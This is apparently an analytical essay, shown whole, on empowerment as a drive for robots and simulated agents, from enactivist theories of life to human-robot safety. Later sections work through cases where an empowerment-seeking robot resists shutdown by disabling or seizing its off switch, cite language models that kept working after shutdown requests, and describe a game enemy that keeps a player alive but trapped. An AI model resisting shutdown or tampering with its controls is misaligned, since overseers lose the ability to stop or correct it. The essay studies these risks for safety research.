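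Froese and Ziemke take their alternative from the philosopher Hans Jonas. A machine exists whether or not it is running, so a robot with a flat battery is still the same robot. An organism has to keep going in order to exist at all, which Froese and Ziemke call "being by doing". In a living cell, the metabolism builds the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism's chemicals together. If either fails, the cell stops existing, so events can be good or bad for the cell itself.

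Froese and Ziemke derive two design principles from this contrast. *Constitutive autonomy* requires a system to produce and sustain itself, as a cell does. By this standard alone, every event that doesn't destroy the system is equally good. *Adaptivity* adds degrees by requiring the system to detect when it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive, and act to turn back.

Few machines come close to making themselves. EcoBot-II is a robot designed to power itself by feeding plant and animal matter to microbes in fuel cells. Froese and Ziemke argue that even if it could feed itself indefinitely, its need for energy would still be imposed from outside, because it doesn't make itself. They allow that the loop of foraging and energy production might count as a self-sustaining system in its own right. Their better examples are simulated cells, including one by Ikegami and Suzuki that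 constantly broke and repaired its membrane. As a side effect, it moved towards higher concentrations of its raw material, although nobody had programmed it to search.

In 2009, no artificial system fully met both principles. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) reported in *The Problem of Meaning* that self-producing agents had proved difficult to design. They explored an easier target, a robot whose habits last only as long as it keeps acting them out.

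Froese and Ziemke acknowledge in a footnote that meaning doesn't follow from a precarious existence by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge the step by how coherent a theory it gives. They also expect a practical benefit. An ordinary self-regulating machine protects a few variables, such as its temperature, but not the mechanism that regulates them. A self-producing machine would protect that mechanism too. They note, however, that engineers don't usually want their products to fall apart when the power runs out.

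### Zero empowerment as the limit of viability

Froese and Ziemke left open what quantity an artificial agent could use to tell how close it is to ceasing to exist. Guckelsberger and Salge (2016), in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, proposed empowerment. Their argument has four steps:

1. A precarious agent needs energy and materials, and to get them it must be able to act on the world and perceive the results.
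2. Empowerment measures this ability and is zero when the agent has lost it.
3. An agent with zero empowerment can no longer meet its needs, so it will eventually fall apart unless something outside rescues it. Zero empowerment therefore marks the boundary of viability.
4. An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero preserves, among other things, its ability to keep its empowerment above zero. The process maintains itself, as a living organisation does.

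The third step leads Guckelsberger and Salge to define death, unusually, as the point after which an agent cannot recover by itself. By this definition, a deactivated robot is dead even if every part is intact, and they infer that a robot maintaining its empowerment would try to prevent its deactivation. They distinguish this from a later, irreversible death, when decay has destroyed the robot's organisation and nobody could restore it.

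They also compare empowerment with energy level, the variable a designer might more naturally choose. A robot can be off with a full battery, so a high energy level doesn't show that it can still act. It can't be off without its empowerment being zero. Guckelsberger and Salge claim that the match between death and zero empowerment holds in both directions, but with a limited horizon it doesn't. The table shows where each measure goes wrong:

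| Robot's situation | Energy level | Empowerment | Will it act again without help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off, with a full battery | High | Zero | No |
| Nearly flat, but beside its charger | Low | Positive | Yes |
| Paused by a timer for longer than its horizon | High | Zero | Yes |
| Moving freely, but certain to run flat soon after its horizon ends | Low | Positive | Not for long |

Empowerment is a better measure of whether a robot has lost control, whatever the cause. Energy level can give an earlier warning when the cause is a draining battery, because the charge starts falling long before the moment it runs out is within the robot's horizon.

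To argue for adaptivity, Guckelsberger and Salge point out that empowerment comes in degrees. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge in the wind. The agent is either alive or dead, but it is more likely to be blown off near the edge, so it can rate the edge as worse than the middle. It needs no reserve of health for this, only some uncertainty about what will happen. As further evidence, they cite the simulations with scarce food, where agents often survived, though some let themselves starve.

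The fourth step is the weakest. A robot that stays charged also preserves its ability to stay charged, but nobody would call it alive for that reason. Empowerment covers more threats than a battery gauge does, but an agent that preserves its ability to walk by avoiding a pit still hasn't produced the legs it walks on. Guckelsberger and Salge's argument therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that agents driven by empowerment are self-producing in the required sense.

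They concede that maximising empowerment doesn't by itself make an agent's existence precarious. The danger has to come from the agent's dependence on its surroundings or from a designer, and most robots can be turned off and on again without harm. They also acknowledge that they take the agent's boundary as given, and say it is unclear whether an agent that formed by itself would maintain one. Froese and Ziemke knew of no way to test for such a boundary outside chemistry and biology.

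### From mortality to care

The research proposal *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* would deliberately introduce the danger that artificial agents lack. Another version of the proposal, *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), notes that people currently shield artificial agents from physical danger by maintaining the hardware they run on. It would expose agents to two conditions named after ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

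*Being-in-the-world* means that the agent's sensors, motors and decision-making are part of the environment, so events can alter or damage them. *Being-towards-death* means that the agent drifts towards terminal states unless it uses energy to avoid them. The drift reflects the tendency of physical systems towards disorder, which makes some changes much harder to undo than others. For example, smashing a glass jar is much harder to undo than taking off its lid, and entering a terminal state is the extreme case.

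Christov-Moore and colleagues argue from these conditions in three stages. First, a mortal agent has to act to keep itself intact, so it needs a drive to do so. Second, because it can't foresee everything it will need, it benefits from general control over its future, which empowerment measures. Third, it may come to care for others, because it can reuse its model of its own body to understand theirs, its survival may depend on theirs, and helping them can extend its striving beyond its own death.

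The first stage assumes part of what it is meant to explain. Terminal states give an agent a reason to avoid them only if the agent already prefers to continue. Evolution can produce that preference, since organisms without it tend to leave fewer descendants, but someone has to build it into a designed agent or set up a similar selection process. The second stage is plausible as general advice, though Christov-Moore and colleagues qualify it by noting that sleep temporarily lowers empowerment but may be necessary for long-term survival.

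The argument depends most on its third stage, which has the least support. An agent benefits from a partner's survival only when it needs that partner, and mortality alone doesn't make an agent want something to outlive it. Christov-Moore and colleagues present their work as a research programme and report no simulations of their own. They leave several questions for future work, including whether embodiment alone can produce reliable helpfulness.

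They recognise that a self-preserving agent may put itself first. They write that empowerment can be zero-sum, because an agent that forces another into its service gains control at the other's expense. They expect the outcome to depend heavily on the environment and on the kinds of bodies other agents have. They also think that complex machines will eventually run into physical limits, and that the greater danger is a machine that reaches those limits with no purpose beyond itself. They hope that shared vulnerability can be a basis for trust.

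But vulnerability also creates competing needs, because a machine that wears out needs energy and spare parts that people may want for something else. The agents with too little food were all mortal and needed the same store, and none had any reason to leave food for the others' sake.

### An experiment on sharing food

Christov-Moore and colleagues cite an early version of the closest available experiment, which Yoshida and Man (2025) describe more fully in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Yoshida and Man modelled their simplest world on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, can eat food or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each has high or low energy. High energy drops to low with probability 0.1 per step unless the agent gets food, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

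The Possessor's reward is the reduction in its *drive*, a measure of unmet need that is about 0.05 at high energy and 3 at low energy. Yoshida and Man compared a Possessor concerned only with its own drive, one that could also see the Partner's energy, and one whose drive included the Partner's:

$$D=D_{\text{possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The Possessor learned to share food only when its own drive included the Partner's need. Seeing that need made no difference without this combined drive. When the Possessor had the combined drive and could also see the need, it passed food more selectively, at times when the Partner was low.

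The same pattern appeared in a corridor where the Possessor had to carry food to a trapped Partner. In one version, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy from its expression, after learning how its own energy shaped its own expression. When the Possessor used this inference only as information, the pair survived for 342 steps on average, compared with about 333 for a Partner that starts at its ideal energy level and never eats. When the Possessor also had the combined drive, the pair survived for 2,812 steps.

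These results count against the idea that seeing another's vulnerability is enough to produce care, but they are less decisive about shared mortality. The run ended for both agents if the Partner starved, yet a selfish Possessor may have had no reason to prevent this. A Possessor that eats at every step stays at high energy, so its drive stays constant and its reward is zero from then on. If the program also gives the end of the run a value of zero, as is usual, the Possessor loses nothing when the Partner dies. A fairer test would add a reward for each step alive and see whether selfish agents then learned to share.

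The combined drive also gives priority to the Possessor's own needs. If both agents are low and there is one meal, eating it reduces the drive by 2.94, while passing it on reduces it by only 1.47. The experiment concerns the Partner's needs, not its empowerment. A Partner with no actions has zero empowerment however well fed it is, so the result doesn't support the further claim that mortal agents will learn to empower others.

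### Whether a formula can put anything at stake

The main criticism of all these designs is that the agent only appears to have something at stake. In a simulation, death may mean only that some commands stop working. The computer is unharmed, and the researcher can run the program again. The value placed on survival also comes from the designer, not the agent. Froese and Ziemke argue that a built-in value system merely makes the link between sensors and motors more complicated. If the designer put a minus sign in front of the empowerment formula, the same machine would seek out pits instead of avoiding them.

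Guckelsberger and Salge reply that empowerment is intrinsic enough. It depends on the agent's own sensors and actuators and needs no inputs labelled "hunger" or "good". They grant that it doesn't truly emerge from the agent, but argue that if the agent's existence is precarious, empowerment tracks something on which that existence depends. This distinguishes empowerment from an arbitrary rule, such as staying on the left side of a table, but doesn't explain why the machine should want more of it.

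Froese and Ziemke argue that an evolutionary history can't explain what makes a goal an agent's own. They therefore don't accept the reply that organisms didn't choose their drives either, and that natural selection removed the drives that worked against survival. They think a goal's being the agent's own depends on what the system is doing now to keep itself in existence. By that standard, a physical robot would come closer to having its own goals if it had to keep repairing its controller to stop it from decaying. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest simulating such decay, but Froese and Ziemke described it as still disputed whether a simulation of a self-producing system can itself be self-producing.

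A mathematical description can't settle whether a machine has anything at stake. Kiverstein and colleagues point out that the free energy principle, a theory of how organisms keep themselves within their expected states, can also describe a swinging pendulum as if it were making inferences. A machine that fits a formula for self-maintenance may have no more at stake than the pendulum. But it will still avoid whatever scores zero under the formula, so it may still be hard to stop.

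## A robot that is switched off when it comes near people

Many factory robots shut down as soon as a person comes near them. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, modelled a mobile robot with this kind of safeguard and calculated its empowerment at different positions around a person. The robot's empowerment is zero within the shutdown distance, so a robot that maximised its own empowerment would try not to get that close, even without an instruction to stay switched on.

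Salge and Polani consider a kill switch a "drastic and crude" response to danger. Stopping a robot during a vital task can hurt someone, and sometimes the robot has to move to prevent harm. In The Conversation's *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans*, Salge gives the examples of a self-driving car that must move to avoid a collision and a care robot that must catch an old person who falls. These are good objections to stopping automatically whenever a person is close, but weaker objections to a switch that somebody presses after deciding that the robot should stop.

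Salge and Polani wanted a more general guide to action, and they modelled it on Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Those laws require a robot not to harm people or let them come to harm, to obey them, and to protect itself, in that order of priority. Because robots can't reliably interpret words such as "harm", Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate. They used human empowerment for the first law, transfer empowerment from the person to the robot for the second, and the robot's own empowerment for the third. They don't claim that these quantities are a complete account of ethical behaviour.

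### Empowerment around a person

The robot moves across a flat floor that has obstacles and one person on it, and it senses only its own position. It can't act within a fixed distance of the person. Salge and Polani calculated the robot's empowerment at each position it might occupy and plotted the results as a map. They accounted for the person's movement over the next three steps by sampling 2,000 random paths the person might take.

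The robot also has low empowerment just outside the shutdown distance, because the person might step towards it. Suppose the robot could reach any of 16 new positions, but there is a probability $q$ that the person stops it before it moves. If that happens, its final position reveals nothing about the action it chose. Its empowerment is therefore

$$(1-q)\log_2 16 = 4(1-q)\ \text{bits}$$

If the person is equally likely to step left or right, and a step to either side would stop a robot there, the robot has 2 bits of empowerment on either side. If it knows that the person will step left, it has 0 bits on the left and 4 on the right.

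Salge and Polani likewise changed only the prediction of the person's movement between their two maps, from a vague one to a more accurate one in which the person heads for the upper left. The area of zero empowerment shifted in that direction, and the contrast between good and bad positions became sharper. The robot could then keep more of its empowerment while near the person by staying behind them.

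A greedy robot would therefore move out of the person's way. Once the person could no longer reach it within three steps, they would stop affecting its score. Salge and Polani expect such a robot to drift away over time, since nothing draws it back. It might return if the person could charge or repair it, but only if its model included this benefit and its horizon was long enough. Salge and Polani did not simulate a robot moving through this world, so these are inferences from the maps.

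According to the paper, the person can disable the robot selectively by moving towards or away from it, so the stop seems to be temporary. With a three-step horizon, though, a stop of three steps or more scores the same as a permanent shutdown, so a person who wanted to stop the robot by walking up to it might have to corner it first.

### Avoiding people because they are unpredictable

An empowerment-seeking agent may keep away from others even if they can't disable it. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two discs, each 30 centimetres across, that bounced off each other without damage. Each second, the first disc could turn by up to 45 degrees before accelerating. It sensed its position and velocity, and its horizon was four steps. The second disc turned at random, moved in a straight line or stayed still. The first disc's model included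 the second disc's behaviour, except for the random turns.

For each starting position, the researchers simulated 625 action sequences ten times each. A possible collision with the randomly turning disc lowered empowerment substantially, because the same actions could end in different places. Collisions with the other two kinds of disc lowered it much less. The researchers then ran a greedy agent from a series of slightly different starting points. Only three of its paths hit the randomly turning disc, while most hit the disc that moved in a straight line.

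Unpredictability is therefore enough to produce avoidance, which this study observed in behaviour as well as on a map. In the shutdown model, the person is both unpredictable and able to stop the robot, and better prediction removes only the unpredictability. Even a robot that predicts with certainty that the person will walk up and stop it has zero empowerment.

Salge and colleagues note that if collisions broke the agent's motors, it would avoid all collisions, predictable or not. They suggest that a designer who wanted strict avoidance could make the agent believe that any collision would disable it, even if this were false. The agent's caution would then depend on a false belief, which it might lose by learning from harmless collisions.

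### A robot that followed a person

The shutdown model is a simplified version of a physical robot that Leu, Ristić-Durrant and colleagues (2013) built to follow a human co-worker. Their program learned from 950 data points how the speeds of the two wheels changed the robot's position. It used what it had learned to calculate an empowerment map of the test room in advance. While the robot was running, the program raised the scores of places near the person so that the robot would follow.

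In the path Leu and colleagues show, the robot went around obstacles to a position that was no further from the person than the spot directly behind them but left it more room to move. This was a real robot acting on an empowerment map, but the map didn't include the person's behaviour. The robot kept its distance because the researchers had manually set the value of every position within 1 metre of the person to zero. The test therefore doesn't show that a robot would learn from its own empowerment to avoid people who can stop it.

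The robot also had an automatic stop, in which a safety controller cut power to the wheels if the laser scanner detected an obstacle in a rectangular area in front of the robot. In the empowerment calculation, a move into an obstacle left the robot where it was, and it could try another move at the next step. The program therefore treated this stop like a wall, which removes only some of the robot's options, rather than like death.

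A second emergency stop cut the power if a critical software module failed to send its regular signal. Leu and colleagues describe an empowerment calculation that doesn't include this stop. An empowerment-seeking robot responds only to the stops its model includes, so this robot had no reason to avoid the second one.

### A companion in the line of fire

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton's game companion also kept away from a player who could disable it. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns in a dungeon, where they can move, shoot in the direction they face or do nothing. The companion at first expected the player to act at random, so it tended to stay out of the player's line of fire.

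Guckelsberger and colleagues fixed this with a trust assumption. Before the companion averages over what the player might do next, the program removes any action $a$ for which

$$p(s'\mid s,a)>\tau,\qquad \mathfrak{E}(s)>0,\qquad \mathfrak{E}(s')=0$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after the player's action, $\mathfrak{E}$ is the companion's empowerment and $\tau$ is a small threshold. The companion assumes that the player won't do anything that has more than a small chance of killing it immediately, but it still expects shots that would only wound it. It also compares its empowerment before and after the player's action to avoid attributing an enemy's damage to the player.

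The change made positions within the player's shooting range more attractive, so the companion could stay near the player. The researchers calculated maps for this scenario and recorded the companion's behaviour on video. The evidence comes from staged scenes and does not include a count of how often the companion survived.

If the assumption is false, the companion can walk into danger without any drop in its score. Suppose a spot in the line of fire offers 3 bits and a safe spot offers 2.8, and one of the player's six possible actions would kill the companion in the exposed spot. Without the trust assumption, the exposed spot is worth 5/6 × 3, or 2.5 bits, so the companion chooses the safe one. With the assumption, it chooses the exposed spot however often the player shoots. If the player shoots one time in six, the companion has only a 16 per cent chance of surviving ten turns there. The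 safe spot is the better choice once the player shoots more than about 7 per cent of the time.

Salge and Polani suggest that trust would let a real robot concentrate on actual threats, rather than guard against malevolent or negligent people. But negligence is an actual threat, because people back into machines and press the wrong buttons. A robot that assumes such accidents won't happen can't prepare for them. As improvements, Guckelsberger and colleagues propose learning how the player actually behaves, and adjusting the probabilities of harmful and helpful actions gradually instead of ruling some actions out entirely.

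The robot's misplaced trust could help someone who wants to stop it. If the robot in the shutdown model assumed that the person would never come close enough to disable it, it would no longer have a reason to avoid the area just outside the shutdown distance. It would still avoid moving within that distance, where its empowerment would be zero, but the person could walk up to it more easily.

### Giving the person influence over the robot

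Trust removes a reason for the robot to keep away from people, but the robot still needs a reason to stay near them. To provide one, Salge and Polani use transfer empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from the person's movements to the robot's sensor. The sensor registers the robot's position. If the robot maximises this capacity, it should stay where the person can affect it.

In the shutdown model, transfer empowerment is slightly raised in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance. When the robot is in this ring, the person can stop it by stepping forward or leave it free to drive on by stepping back. If the robot would otherwise certainly drive on, and these are the only two results, the person's choice can carry at most 1 bit. Further out, the person can't reach the robot within the horizon, and well inside the shutdown distance, the robot stays still whatever the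 person does.

The robot's own empowerment begins to fall in the same ring. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is limited, so the person gains control as the robot loses it. If the robot chooses its actions $A$ independently of the person's actions $A_h$, then

$$I(A;S)+I(A_h;S)\le H(S)$$

where $S$ is the robot's final position. If this position can take 16 values, the two have at most 4 bits to share. The limit applies to the information they actually send at the same time. It doesn't apply to two capacities calculated separately, each on the assumption that the other party stays out of the way.

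The conflict was milder between the linked pendulums that Shah and colleagues simulated. When two pendulums cooperated, each generally had less empowerment than a strong pendulum that dominated a weak one, but both still had plenty.

A person can also influence a robot without standing close enough to stop it. In another of Salge and Polani's maps, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Transfer empowerment is then highest at a distance, where the robot has a clear view and the safety mechanism hasn't disabled it. The person could learn to direct such a robot with gestures, although Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from giving it spoken orders. They programmed the copying rule, so the map shows how much influence the rule gives the person, but it isn't evidence that a robot would adopt the rule. The standard calculation also fixes each action sequence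 in advance, so an agent can't calculate the benefit of reacting to somebody before the horizon ends.

Transfer empowerment measures how much a person influences the robot, so any reliable response can increase it, even if it isn't what the person asked for. For example, if a robot backs away one step whenever the person steps forward, the person can control its position precisely but may never get close enough to switch it off. To make the robot stop on request, a designer would have to specify which response the person should get.

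The game companion uses transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from its own actions to the player's perceptions. This also kept it close to the player, and it followed them through a narrow corridor that it would otherwise have avoided. Salge and Polani usually prefer the direction from person to robot, because the reverse can reward a robot for taking control away from the person.

### What the weights decide

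The simplest way to combine the three quantities is a weighted sum. Under the greedy rule, the robot chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$\alpha_R\,\mathfrak{E}_R+\alpha_H\,\mathfrak{E}_H+\alpha_T\,\mathfrak{E}_{H\to R}$$

where the terms are the robot's own empowerment, human empowerment and transfer empowerment from the person to the robot. Salge and Polani considered ranking them strictly, as Asimov did with his laws. But nearly every action changes human empowerment at least slightly, so the other two would hardly ever affect the choice.

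Another of their maps shows what human empowerment adds when a laser blocks a person's path but doesn't harm the robot. Human empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in their way. The robot's incentive to block the laser becomes strong only when the person is near the beam.

The weights can determine whether the robot goes where the person can stop it. Suppose that moving to the edge of the shutdown zone lowers the robot's own empowerment from 4 bits to 2, raises transfer empowerment from 0 bits to 1 and leaves human empowerment unchanged. The robot will move there only if $\alpha_T$ is more than twice $\alpha_R$. If $\alpha_T$ is 0.3 and $\alpha_R$ is 0.2, moving would lose it 0.4 and gain it 0.3, so it stays away.

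Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton chose the companion's weights by experiment. The companion followed the player through the corridor only if the weight on transfer empowerment was at least 0.3. In another scene, enemies threatened both characters at once. When the player would be wounded but not killed, the companion first saved itself and then shot the player's attacker. When the player had only one health point left, the companion sacrificed itself.

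In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) created an enemy with almost the same formula by giving the player's empowerment a negative weight. The table compares three characters from the two studies. In both studies, transfer empowerment runs from the computer-controlled character to the player.

| Character | Weight on its own empowerment | Weight on the player's empowerment | Weight on transfer empowerment | Behaviour |
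|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Follows and protects the player |
| Opportunist | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Stays in its own area and shoots the player if they enter |
| Daredevil | 0.1 or 0 | −1 | 0.1 | Chases the player and shoots |

The enemies looked three steps ahead and the companion only two, and they had different abilities, so the weights don't explain every difference in their behavior. But the opportunist and the daredevil both had a ranged attack in the same arena, and the enemy took more risks when its own empowerment had a lower weight.

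The researchers gave an enemy the opportunist's weights and the ability to push and heal. It pushed the player into lava, then healed them just enough to keep them alive but too weak to escape. A living player gave the enemy something to control, which increased its own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on the enemy's own empowerment, it let the player die. A character may therefore keep a person alive for its own benefit without keeping them free.

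Salge and Polani would prefer weights that weren't arbitrary. They conjecture that a robot maximising human empowerment over a long enough horizon would protect itself and respond to people anyway, because a working, responsive robot gives people more options later. In their example, a robot must either scratch one person or allow every robot on Earth to be destroyed. If it strictly followed the order of Asimov's laws, it would have to let the robots be destroyed. If it looked further ahead, it might scratch the person, because losing all the robots would leave people worse off.

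They didn't test this conjecture, and the long horizon it needs is the hardest part to compute. Salge told Quanta Magazine in 2017 that his group had not yet put the model on a real robot, because calculating the empowerment of both a robot and a person far ahead in a realistic environment was difficult. If the conjecture is right, a robot's self-protection would also depend on how useful it estimates itself to be, so a robot that overestimated how much people needed it would protect itself too much.

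## Whether an empowerment-seeking agent would resist being switched off

Salge and Polani modelled a robot that could only keep away from the person who stopped it. A robot that can reach its own off switch has more options. In the best-known claim about such a robot, Guckelsberger and Salge argued in 2016 that deactivation reduces empowerment to zero, so a robot that maintains its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down". They derived this from the definition of empowerment and did not simulate it. Whether a given robot would resist shutdown depends on its model, its horizon and how it chooses actions.

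### What the claim requires

Four conditions have to hold before the robot has a reason to interfere:

- Its model includes the switch. A robot whose model leaves the switch out gives a state the same score whether or not somebody is about to press it.
- Its horizon reaches the effects of a press. A greedy robot that looks three steps ahead ignores a shutdown due in ten, and by the time it notices, the switch may be out of reach.
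- Some available action changes the chance of a press or its effect. Otherwise the switch lowers the score of every option equally.
- Its model doesn't predict a restart within the horizon.

A robot that learns its model from experience may wrongly predict what follows a permanent shutdown. It records nothing while it is off, so if its log joins the last reading before it was switched off to the first reading after it restarted, the shutdown will look like a sudden jump from one situation to another. The robot would then expect the same jump from a shutdown that was meant to be permanent, and might not resist it.

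### A switch that somebody might press

Suppose that a robot can bring about eight distinguishable outcomes within a horizon of three steps, which gives it 3 bits of empowerment. At each step there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody presses the switch, for reasons unrelated to the robot's actions. A press at any of the three steps makes the final reading uninformative, as a stop did for the robot near a person. The robot's empowerment is therefore

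$$0.9^3\times\log_2 8=0.729\times 3\approx 2.19\ \text{bits}$$

With the switch disabled, the robot's empowerment is 3 bits. A greedy robot would disable the switch if it could do so in one action and would otherwise be equally well placed afterwards. Its choice depends only on empowerment in the next state, so wasting a step doesn't count against the action. If the switch is further away, the robot will approach it only if its empowerment rises along the way.

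Guckelsberger and Salge wrote about a robot that *maintains* its empowerment above zero, which they treat as a special case of maximising it. At 2.19 bits, the robot here is in no danger of reaching zero. If it only had to stay above zero, it could leave the switch alone until a press was practically certain, but a robot that maximises empowerment interferes much earlier.

People usually switch a robot off because of something it does. Suppose a robot has eight possible destinations, and someone will switch it off only if it enters any of four forbidden ones. The robot can then produce five readings, one for each safe destination and one for "off", so its empowerment is 2.32 bits. Disabling the switch would restore the full 3 bits, even if the robot would never have gone to the forbidden destinations. A robot with an ordinary task that never took it to those places would have no reason to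 tamper with the switch.

The robot could raise its empowerment further by taking control of the switch. If nobody else could press it, "off" would become a ninth outcome the robot could choose, and its empowerment would be 3.17 bits. As with the pit in the corridor, the option of shutting down adds to the score even though the robot would never use it.

### When disabling is worth the cost

An agent that sums its empowerment over time has to weigh the cost of disabling the switch. Let a second robot receive 3 bits at every step while it is running, with a discount factor of 0.9. Disabling the switch takes effect at once but uses up one step, in which the robot receives only 1 bit. After that it is safe, so disabling is worth $1+0.9\times 30=28$ bits. If the robot leaves the switch alone and somebody presses it with probability $p$ after each step, the total is

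$$V=\frac{3}{1-0.9(1-p)}$$

At a press rate of 10 per cent, this is only 15.8 bits. Disabling pays whenever the rate is above about 0.8 per cent.

The table compares this with a switch that only pauses the robot for one step, during which it receives nothing:

| Chance of a press per step | Leaving a shutdown switch alone | Leaving a one-step pause switch alone | Disabling either switch |
|---|---|---|---|
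| 0.5% | 28.7 | 29.9 | 28 |
| 1% | 27.5 | 29.7 | 28 |
| 5% | 20.7 | 28.7 | 28 |
| 10% | 15.8 | 27.5 | 28 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 20.7 | 28 |

The robot tolerates the pause switch up to a press rate of about 8 per cent, ten times its limit for the shutdown switch. Its limit for the pause switch falls quickly as pauses get longer, to about 1.2 per cent for a pause of ten steps, because a robot with this discount factor gives little weight to what it could do after a delay that long.

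A more patient robot is much harder to switch off. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would leave the shutdown switch alone at any press rate below 50 per cent, but with 0.99 it would disable the switch if the chance of a press were above roughly 1 in 15,000 per step. These thresholds count only the steps the robot would lose after a press. If the robot's horizon also included the risk of a press, each running step at a 10 per cent press rate would score 2.19 bits instead of 3, and leaving the switch alone would be worth only 11.5 bits.

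### Why a short pause is not a small death

The table gives a paused step 0 bits, which is too low if the pause is shorter than the horizon. Like the corridor agent held still for one step, the robot can still influence its final reading once it regains control. Suppose the eight outcomes come from two choices at each of three steps. A one-step pause then leaves two free steps and so four outcomes, or 2 bits. A two-step pause leaves 1 bit, and a pause of three steps or more leaves none. If the robot in the table received 2 bits for a paused step, it would tolerate the pause switch up to a press rate of about 28 per cent.

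An operator can reduce an empowerment-seeking robot's resistance to being stopped by keeping interruptions short and rare. But a robot that wrongly predicts a permanent shutdown may resist even a harmless pause for maintenance.

### Two sources of resistance

Most research on shutdown concerns agents with a task other than seeking empowerment. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) says that self-preservation in such agents is "not caused by a built-in instinct". A rational agent can't achieve its objective if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on until it has finished. How strongly it resists depends on how much reward it would lose, and it won't resist if the task is complete or if it receives the same reward either way.

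An empowerment-seeking robot's objective measures its ability to act, so losing that ability is a loss in itself. The robot therefore has a reason to resist shutdown for as long as it has options to lose. A designer can't remove that reason by letting the robot finish its work first, because it has no task to finish.

Tests of language models provide evidence only of the task-related kind. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that some models kept working after a shutdown request. In 12 to 26 per cent of these cases, depending on the setting, the stated reason was that the task came first.

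A theorem by Turner and colleagues brings the two sources closer together. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that many decision problems represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, and that an agent in such a state has less power to pursue other goals. Under a wide range of rewards, agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conclude that "survival is power-seeking relative to dying". A particular reward can still favour shutdown, but an empowerment-seeking agent is rewarded directly for having options.

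*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. That step is easier to justify for an empowerment-seeking agent, because a resource directly raises the agent's empowerment if it lets the agent produce more distinguishable outcomes within its horizon. The step still doesn't always hold, since resources that the agent can't use within that horizon add nothing.

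High empowerment doesn't make an agent resist being switched off unless empowerment is part of its objective. *Active Inference* describes an agent in a T-shaped maze whose two arms are both traps, one containing cheese and the other giving a shock. The agent wants the cheese, so it first looks at a cue that shows which arm has it. This raises its empowerment from 1 bit to 1.58 bits. It then walks into the trap with the cheese, where its empowerment is zero.

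*Active Inference* also concludes that as an agent's empowerment rises, people have to rely less on external controls and more on shaping its preferences. The maze doesn't test this conclusion. A power switch works as well on a robot with 10 bits of empowerment as on one with 1 bit, if neither can interfere with it. Control depends on whether the robot can interfere with the switch, and the total number of bits doesn't show that.

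### Hiding interruptions from the learner

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proposes a way to stop agents from learning to avoid interruptions. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them inside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

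Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own policy. The imposed actions then look to the robot like its own choices. The robot should learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already does this because it values the next state by the best action available there. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the action the robot actually takes next, so interruptions lower its estimates. A small modification to Sarsa fixes this.

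In one of their examples, with a discount factor of 0.5, an agent can stay where nobody interrupts it and collect a reward of 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8, or follow a route that gives a reward of 1 per step, for a total of 2. If somebody interrupts the agent on that route at least half the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to avoid the route, while Q-learning continues to value it at 2.

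Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and that only the learning needs protection. With empowerment, interruptions can also affect the reward, because the agent calculates it from a model of what its actions do. If the program records the action that the robot *intended*, the model will learn that intended actions often fail near the switch. Empowerment will drop there, and even Q-learning will avoid the area. If the program records the action that the operator *imposed*, the model will still link each action to its usual result, and empowerment can stay at 3 bits.

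Another option is to delete the interrupted periods from the robot's training data, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. If somebody stops the robot whenever it turns left, deleting those episodes removes the evidence that it can turn left. The deletion itself could then lower the robot's estimated empowerment.

Safe interruptibility could thus work for an empowerment-seeking learner if the stops are temporary and the program records them correctly. It doesn't extend to a permanent shutdown. The results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent can't leave an absorbing off state. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much larger class of environments, but an interruption in that result is also a policy that the agent follows temporarily.

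An agent that already has an accurate model, like the lava agents, presents a different problem because it can predict an interruption without having experienced one. Hudson (2026) similarly objects in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the method requires a description of the world that includes neither the agent nor its shutdown signals. A designer can meet that requirement by leaving the switch out of the model, but a capable learner may discover the switch anyway.

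### Uncertainty about what people want

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take another approach, in which the robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, although it doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it proceed or switch it off. Let $U$ be the action's value to the person, with shutdown worth zero. A rational person allows the action only when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth

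$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\ge\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

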